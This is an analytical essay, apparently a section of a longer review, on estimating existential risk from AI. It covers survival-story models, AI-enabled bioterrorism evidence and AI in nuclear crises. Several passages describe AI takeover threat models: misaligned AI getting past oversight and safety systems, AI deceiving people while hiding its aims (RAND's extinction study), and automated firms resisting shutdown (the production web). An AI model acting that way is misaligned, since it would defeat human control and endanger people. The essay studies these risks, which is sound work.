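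Barak guesses that if AI goes badly, it will be through the hot mess. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. Construction of new data centres slows, computing power becomes scarce, and companies save it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and restricts new models to laboratories and national security, and China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

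The hot mess scenario is a chain that combines parts of other routes, so forecasters can easily miss it if they model each route separately. None of its early events is a catastrophe, so a forecaster who asked only whether misuse, unemployment or political backlash would be catastrophic alone could answer no each time. The danger comes from several of these events happening together.

Barak also warns that reducing the risk from one route can increase the risk from another. Limiting the strongest models to the government and a few trusted companies would make them harder for terrorists to use, but it would also concentrate power. If a policy lowered the risk from misuse by two percentage points and raised the risk from concentration of power by three, it would make things worse overall, but anyone who modelled only misuse would count it as an improvement.

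### Writing the same event both ways

We can describe any event in either conjunctive or disjunctive form, so logic doesn't settle which one AI catastrophe is. If survival requires both A and B, catastrophe happens if A fails or B fails. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance and B has a 75 percent chance given A. The probability of survival is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent probability of catastrophe. We also get 40 percent by adding the 20 percent chance that A fails to the 20 percent chance (0.8 × 0.25) that A holds and B fails.

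Carlsmith's chain makes avoiding catastrophe disjunctive. The catastrophe he describes requires all six premises to be true, so humanity avoids it if any one is false. His figures imply a 94.9 percent chance that at least one is false, which is 100 percent minus his 5.1 percent estimate for catastrophe.

A long list of conditions doesn't show that an outcome is unlikely, either. If ten conditions each have a 99 percent chance of being true, there is about a 90 percent chance that all of them are. When Soares says catastrophe is disjunctive, his substantive claim is that survival has several requirements, that each could easily fail, and that nothing else will save us if one does. People can check those claims against the world, and rephrasing the argument with "or" instead of "and" doesn't change them.

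### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also model how humanity could survive. They list four *survival stories*, any one of which would be enough, whereas Soares lists things that must all go right. They start with a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. The first premise is false in two of the stories and the second is false in the other two, and each story has its own weakness.

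- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. Against this, the field has a great deal of money and talent, and roughly human-level systems might already be dangerous.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make AI powerful enough. But the whole world would have to agree, while each country has a reason to keep the benefits of AI for itself.
- *Alignment*: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us. The difficulty is that AI and humans may want the same resources, and humans plan to control AI systems that might prefer to be free.
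- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any AI that tries to destroy us. This would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, and most safety measures depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

Catastrophe requires every story to fail. The formula is a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails given that) × P(alignment fails given both) × P(oversight fails given all three)

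Cappelen and colleagues try it out on several imaginary forecasters. Each percentage in this table is the chance that a story succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
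| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the stories' chances of failure are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to a 21.6 percent risk of catastrophe. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. They also miscalculate the risk for a forecaster who gives each story between 5 and 25 percent. They put it at roughly 24 to 81 percent, but with four stories the lower end should be about 32 percent. A fifth story at 25 percent would lower it to 24 percent.

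Cappelen and colleagues offer these numbers only as illustrations, but they do conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. If the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving us, powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving. If it does arrive, alignment and oversight would have to succeed more than 75 percent of the time to keep the overall risk below 5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues consider that a lot of confidence to place in two stories with such serious problems. The arithmetic is correct, but someone who thinks alignment will be fairly easy can accept it and still estimate a lower risk.

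The figure also covers a different endpoint and a much longer period than Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people much freedom in their own lives, though Carlsmith might.

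One story can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. This makes oversight look successful, so nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. A forecaster estimating the probability of each story, given that the others have failed, has to allow for such effects and for failures that weaken several safeguards at once.

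Soares and Cappelen et al. can both be right about the structure. Most of Soares's list describes what it would take to build powerful AI safely and use it to protect the world, which is close to the alignment story. That story could need many things to go right and still be only one of four ways to survive. They disagree about how much hope to place in the other three. Soares allows that humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether, for example by learning to copy human brains into computers first, but he is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of.

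Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, thinks that if we assume AI will destroy humanity and then look for ways we might survive, we can divide up those ways better and so better justify our probabilities. This approach also makes optimists explain what they expect to save us. But any future the forecaster forgets to list gets counted as a catastrophe.

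### Lower and upper bounds

Dung builds his commentary on that disadvantage. A forecaster who misses some survival stories will overestimate the risk, so a list of such stories tends to give an upper bound. A list of destruction stories tends to give a lower bound, as a single chain does, and Dung recommends using both kinds of list to set a range for the risk.

Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many powerful, misaligned AIs that keep one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues put this world in their oversight category, but Dung replies that stretching a category doesn't help if the forecaster never considered that case when estimating the category's probability. Adding a final story called "anything else" doesn't help either, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have no idea of. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected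 with Artificial Intelligence* recommends mapping the future with exhaustive taxonomies, but by Dung's argument, a taxonomy can be exhaustive by definition and still leave the forecaster's estimate wrong. Barak's hot mess has a similar problem because he describes it as partly a catch-all. His example gives a forecaster something to estimate, but it covers only one of the ways a hot mess could happen.

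Besides a complete list, the bounds require each story to lead to its stated outcome. A destruction story supports a lower bound only if it includes every necessary step, such as the AI winning the fight, and a survival story supports an upper bound only if humanity would in fact survive. A worldwide ban might prevent powerful AI, but countries could fight a nuclear war over enforcing it. The formula would count that future as safe, even though AI had led to a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues' figure is therefore at best an upper bound on destruction by AI systems, and other routes to catastrophe could take the total risk above it.

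We could turn Carlsmith's six premises into six survival stories, each supposing that one premise is false, and the probability that all six stories fail would still be his 5.1 percent. That figure isn't an upper bound on the risk from AI, because a false premise only rules out the kind of takeover he describes.

The bounds also fail if the individual probabilities are wrong. Carlsmith's 5 percent would be too high for a lower bound if the superforecasters were right about his chain and the other routes added little. Overestimating the chances of the survival stories can make the upper bound too low. If the true risk is 10 percent, an optimist who gives each of the four stories a 60 percent chance gets an upper bound of 2.6 percent.

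Dung suggests a check for such mistakes. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one is wrong. Carlsmith's 5.1 percent and the strong optimist's 0.01 percent fail this test. Their different time frames can't explain the conflict, because a catastrophe before 2070 would also fall within the next few thousand years. Their different endpoints might explain some of it, if many of the takeovers in Carlsmith's estimate left people with a good deal of personal freedom.

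Passing the test proves much less, because a consistent range can still exclude the true risk. If the true risk is 10 percent, for example, a lower bound of 12 percent and an upper bound of 30 percent pass the test even though both are too high. The test detects errors only when they push the lower bound above the upper one, and someone who is too pessimistic about AI will probably raise both. Listing more scenarios can correct for the ones a forecaster forgot, but estimating whether an engineered virus would spread still requires knowledge about viruses.

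## How could misuse and AI-enabled bioweapons lead to catastrophe?

Someone who wants to kill large numbers of people could get help from an AI system. Carlsmith's chain leaves this out because the AI would be doing what its user wanted. Biological weapons are the most plausible way for such misuse to cause a global catastrophe, because a contagious disease, unlike a bomb or a poison, can keep spreading after the attack.

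*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the route in three stages: a model has dangerous capabilities, somebody releases a biological agent, and large numbers of people are hurt or killed. Dividing the route into smaller steps shows where an attack might fail and who would know. Each link in this table assumes that the ones above it hold.

| Link | What has to happen | Who studies it |
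|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody decides to cause an epidemic | Terrorism researchers |
| AI help | AI gives them real help, beyond what they could easily find elsewhere | People who test AI models |
| Practical work | They succeed in making the agent | Laboratory biologists |
| Release and spread | The agent gets out and passes from person to person | Epidemiologists |
| Failed containment | Health authorities don't stop it in time | Public health specialists |

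A skilled team might manage all this without AI, so the risk that AI adds is the chance of such an epidemic with AI minus the chance without it.

### Who would try it

Very few people want to start an epidemic. It could spread to the attacker's own country and would be hard to aim at an enemy. That should deter most governments and terrorist groups, but perhaps not someone whose only goal is to kill as many people as possible.

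*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk from a lone attacker. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1 percent, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The summary on the centre's website gives lower figures, a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and about 10,000 deaths.

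Those expected deaths are an average over many years without an epidemic and a few terrible ones. Dividing 12,000 by the extra 0.85 percent gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and the website's figures give about 2 million. Either toll would be an enormous disaster, but far short of extinction.

The number of people who attempt a biological attack may also depend on how much AI helps. Someone who would otherwise have bought a gun might attempt one if it looked achievable. A forecaster who assumed that the number of bioterrorists would stay the same as in the past would miss these people.

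### What forecasters expected from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability.

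The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year as a baseline, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Over a decade, a risk of 1.5 percent a year would come to 14 percent, compared with 3 percent at the baseline rate. AI's contribution would be closer to the 11-point difference than to the full 14 percent.

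Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. Tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply a risk of 1.5 percent a year. But when the institute later asked 77 forecasters a similar question, their median was still 0.3 percent. The two groups may have held different views. People may also say that a test result would alarm them, then wonder, once it arrives, how much a written test has to do with growing viruses.

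### What happened when beginners tried

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the practical work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

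For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked by themselves in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed them. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

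AI did seem to help people get further. In the AI group, 68.8 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The exception was finishing the DNA assembly, for which the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

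After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The same model gives only about 1.3 for the three core tasks together, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for every task in a sequence would overstate the effect.

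The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

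The trial also couldn't show how much AI helps people who already know some biology. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. A real attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks or with other people, and newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, a real attacker would have to do a good deal more than the participants, who had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, did a simplified version of some of the work, and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

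Part of the argument is about *tacit knowledge*, the skill people pick up by doing something and struggle to write down. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on it as a barrier. One of the paper's examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, though making an explosive is a different skill from making a virus. The trial supports the paper on one point, since more than half of the internet group grew cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it takes tacit knowledge. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks.

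The 77 forecasters in the later survey had predicted the trial's results before seeing them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was for 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 percent, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent.

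After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. That would be slow progress, but participants in the earlier survey had expected the virology test result years later than it came.

### Newer models and trained attackers

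The developers of the newest models publish some evidence about people with more training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, says a model meets the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic tests for CB-2 by asking whether a model could replace the extremely specialised experts a well-resourced team would need.

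In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges it doesn't reach CB-2. Anthropic calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thinks that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic is less sure about beginners. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the release, reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons. So treating a model as CB-1 seems to be partly a precaution. In the system card for the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it is uncertain about this. In July Anthropic classed Claude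 Opus 5, like Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic has since released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5.

These are a company's judgements of its own products, and one of the thresholds has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to cover helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading, a model could save a trained team months of work and still not meet the new threshold. MCNAIR also notes that the latest automated CB-2 test it knew of was from May, before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

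The trial and the system cards are consistent, because AI could help a biologist a lot but a beginner in a laboratory only a little. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates for the two groups. There are far more beginners, but each biologist is more likely to succeed.

### From the laboratory to an epidemic

Most of the steps to a catastrophe remain after success in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which half the beginners using AI completed the core laboratory tasks. The median forecast for the yearly risk of a large outbreak was 1.3 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if only 5 percent of them completed the tasks, so a tenfold rise in laboratory success raised the forecast risk about fourfold.

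The forecasters' definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and experts could cause one too, so some of the risk doesn't depend on beginners. Even in the hypothetical scenario, the forecasters gave almost a 99 percent chance of getting through the year without a large outbreak. They must have expected that few people would try to cause one, or that most who tried would fail at some later step or be stopped by defences.

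Some defences work before anyone releases a pathogen. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute observes that this brings the risk most of the way back to the baseline.

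Once a biological agent is spreading, the outcome depends on how soon health authorities notice it and what they can do. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on exercises that the research organisation RAND held about AI and a viral threat, proposes better biological surveillance and early warning for the United States. It would be a mistake to treat such measures as independent of the earlier ones, because a government that never introduced screening of DNA orders may also be slow to pay for disease surveillance.

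### Could it cause extinction?

The forecasts above set the bar at roughly 100,000 deaths. An extinction forecast also has to explain why nobody would survive. In a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, both experts and superforecasters considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

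RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and doesn't count the collapse of society as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove that hypothesis.

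They examined three methods:

- *Nuclear war*: AI could contribute to one if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people making them, or if it gained control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. The world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't hit everyone or irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
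- *Pathogens*: the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The difficulty is that some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to reach them too.
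- *Climate change*: AI couldn't cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, since people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, however, and a few hundred megatons could make the planet uninhabitable.

Climate came closest to disproving the RAND team's hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND report at length, reports that the team called the industrial gases "a true extinction threat" that could disprove the hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in the threat.

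Whatever the method, the team thought AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without humans. This is another conjunctive model, because AI would fail if it lacked any of the four. In the pandemic scenario, the last requirement is especially hard to meet. The people who ran the power stations and data centres would be dying as well, and AI would still have to find isolated survivors. Even so, Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

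An attacker could also combine methods. The RAND team accepted that a pathogen might not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres. Any remaining survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A forecaster who considers each method separately and concludes that it would leave survivors could therefore underestimate the danger of using them together.

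RAND concluded that extinction by these methods was plausible only if somebody deliberately tried to cause it, and that even then they would face major obstacles. Vermeer opposes stopping AI development because he thinks people care too much about its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that a superintelligence needn't restrict itself to the three methods RAND considered. It also thinks RAND should have asked whether AI could take control, rather than whether it could kill everyone, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could later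 cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The group adds that AI wouldn't need generally capable robots to spread a pathogen, because it could hire people or trick them into doing it. According to The Sociable, though, RAND had already allowed for human help as an alternative to robots.

The point about control is sound, because RAND assumes that everyone is trying to survive, which is the hardest case for the attacker. But Rotterdam is a poor guide to how little force it takes to gain control, because the German army had already invaded the country. Commenters on the reply defended RAND for limiting its scope to ways of killing everyone, and one asked for a concrete example of a method it had missed. The Observatory answered with examples of what a ruler could order a conquered population to do, which would happen after a takeover. These examples are relevant to Carlsmith's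 sixth premise, that such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, but they are little help in judging whether a terrorist with a virus could end humanity.

RAND gave no probability, and Vermeer doubts that such forecasts are much use for policy. A forecaster can't read "very hard" as zero, or "cannot rule out" as a few percent. But the study does identify an extra step between a terrible pandemic and extinction, since something would also have to kill the people who hide from the pandemic.

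### Capable AI without misaligned goals

This extra link affects how capable the AI has to be. For an epidemic that kills a million people, a system that answers questions well might be enough, because a human attacker can do everything else. To kill the last isolated survivors, the attacker would probably need AI that could act in the physical world and keep working after the people maintaining it had died. Such an AI would have to be about as capable as the systems in Carlsmith's chain.

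An AI misused in this way wouldn't need goals that conflicted with its user's. A human can supply RAND's first requirement, the aim of causing extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may begin with a system working as intended. Making AI more obedient could make this route easier, since an obedient system would also obey a murderer. To prevent this, developers would have to make it refuse some users and stop those users from removing the refusals. If we learned that AI would always do what its user wanted, Carlsmith's estimate should fall almost to zero, but we would have no reason to lower our estimate of the risk from engineered epidemics.

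## How could conflict between AI-equipped powers lead to catastrophe?

Two governments could each have AI that did exactly what they ordered and still go to war with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that aligning each AI system with its owner isn't enough to prevent conflict if the owners want different things.

Conflict between AI-equipped powers could arise in a *multipolar* world, in which several states, companies or AI systems hold great power and none controls the rest. Catastrophe could follow if AI makes war between states more likely, faster or more destructive, or if companies and their AI systems compete in a way that unintentionally harms everyone.

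Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, put these two dangers at opposite ends of a taxonomy that sorts large-scale harm from AI by who is accountable for it. They use "diffusion of responsibility" for harm with no single accountable group, and "state weaponization" for harm that an accountable group intended to cause on behalf of a state. Some wars would be hard to sort this way, since two governments can build weapons deliberately and then end up in a war that neither wanted.

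### From a crisis to a permanent catastrophe

The route through war has five links:

1. Two powers enter a crisis that could lead to war.
2. AI changes what their leaders know, what advice they get or how long they have to decide.
3. The crisis escalates to nuclear weapons or something as destructive.
4. Nobody stops the war before it has wrecked much of the world.
5. Humanity dies out or never recovers.

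AI could also start the crisis. In Barak's "hot mess" scenario, for example, one side strikes because it thinks its lead in AI is temporary.

The second link can hold even if no one lets a machine launch missiles. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But a leader who makes the final decision may still rely on AI to summarize intelligence and list the options. Hammond and colleagues report that the company Palantir has already developed military planning tools based on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

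The fifth link is the hardest to establish. RAND's team found no plausible way for a nuclear war to kill everyone, so irreversible collapse is the more likely permanent outcome. Even that is a demanding condition, because survivors would only need to recover enough for a viable future, which Sienicki and Sienicki point out wouldn't require rebuilding today's institutions or technologies.

As with epidemics, an estimate should count only the risk that AI adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a large nuclear war is 0.5 percent without AI and 0.7 percent with it. Over 30 years, those chances grow to about 14 and 19 percent, so AI adds 5 percentage points. If one such war in twenty led to a permanent collapse, AI would add about 0.25 percentage points to existential risk by this route. A forecaster who counted every nuclear war as an AI catastrophe would report 19 percent,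 about 76 times as much.

### Language models as leaders and advisers

Researchers can study how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises. The most detailed such study of how two sides react to each other is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne had three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

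On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had changed was told it was an accident.

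The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

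Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and after only 18 percent of the uses of tactical weapons. Eight of the options were concessions or forms of surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. When models de-escalated, they reduced the violence without giving anything up.

We shouldn't read these percentages as forecasts. Payne gave the models roles to play, including a leader described as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness came from the roles. The games rewarded winning, and losing had no consequences for the models. Only language models played, so we can't tell whether people would have done better under the same rules.

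Jensen and colleagues tested more models on many more situations, but the models had no opponent. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country making the decision, then asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

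Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together made up between 8 percent of answers (for ERNIE) and 23 percent (for GLM). Models chose one or the other 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some answers cited those doctrines, such as China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

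Part of the difference between "under 2 percent" and Payne's 64 to 86 percent comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted games, and a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9 percent of the time, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found, and each turn were independent, it would do so at least once in 26 percent of 16-turn games, which is about the average length of Payne's games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the pressure of an opponent who is also escalating and from differences in the roles and model versions.

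The more worrying result from Jensen and colleagues is that the models often changed their answers. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again.

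In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model plays the only side with nuclear weapons and makes the last move in a conflict, with no possibility of retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test is therefore weak evidence about what a model would recommend inside a military planning tool.

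All this is good evidence that current language models would be unreliable advisers in a nuclear crisis. It is less clear whether they would be worse than human advisers. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but they cite a US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That wargame had no nuclear options. We can't tell from any of these studies how much AI raises the chance of war, because that depends on whether leaders would consult such systems and take their advice.

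### Harm that nobody intends

Critch and Russell illustrate the other mechanism, which doesn't require a war, with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI that helps managers make decisions, and soon the AI can do the managers' jobs. Firms that keep people in charge are slower and more expensive, so they fail. The automated firms prefer to deal with each other because it is faster, and eventually companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing can supply one another without human involvement.

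At first nearly everyone benefits, because goods get cheaper and people who lose their jobs get generous payments. But the AI has learned its goals by imitating business leaders, so it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Once the companies can trade with each other, they have no commercial reason to look after people. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't agree on when or how to shut them down.

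The chain has four links: AI spreads because it is useful, competition pushes firms to hand over control, people fail to agree on slowing down, and the resulting economy no longer needs people. Critch and Russell support the third link by comparing AI to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. The comparison is fair for that link but gives little support to the fourth, because oil companies still need customers and workers, and a fully self-contained economy would be something new.

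The story also overlaps with Carlsmith's chain. If the automated companies fought off attempts to shut them down, his figure would already include some of the resulting disasters.

There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that systems which work well separately can fail together. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Critch and Russell blame the interaction of trading algorithms from many companies, but Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found the algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. People reversed the damage afterwards, which they might not be able to do if the same thing happened between two armies.

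Hammond and colleagues also ran an experiment with simulated drivers. They trained one model to move right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to move left, following Indian rules. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each driver was following a good rule, so testing either one alone would not have revealed a problem.

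The drivers failed despite sharing a goal, and selfish goals can make cooperation harder. Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, in which language models share a resource such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Overfishing a simulated lake is also weak evidence that AI systems would exhaust the planet's resources, and real governments can impose quotas.

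### What each discipline can test

The two mechanisms call on four main fields, none of which covers a whole route.

| Discipline | What it can test | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| International relations | When states in past crises fought, threatened or backed down | Whether states with advanced AI would behave the same way |
| Nuclear strategy | Whether forces could survive a first strike, and how much warning leaders would have | How leaders would act in a nuclear exchange between two armed states, which has never happened |
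| Game theory | Whether an agreement would hold, given what each side wants and knows | Whether the real parties want and know those things |
| Study of complex systems and accidents | How a small fault spreads through connected systems | Whether a simplified model resembles the real network |

Machine-learning researchers can measure how a model behaves in a simulated crisis, but they need experts from the first two fields to judge whether the crisis is realistic. Jensen and colleagues therefore used specialists in both international relations and AI evaluation. The gap is larger for the production web. Hammond and colleagues say that most work on unstable interactions between AI systems has used small, abstract games and simple algorithms.

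### When rivals restrain each other

Rivalry might also protect us, as in Dung's survival story about misaligned AIs that keep one another from taking over. He compares this to the human world, where no one person is powerful enough to destroy humanity. Large groups might be, but they are hard to organise. The story works only if there are enough AI systems and they are bad at working together.

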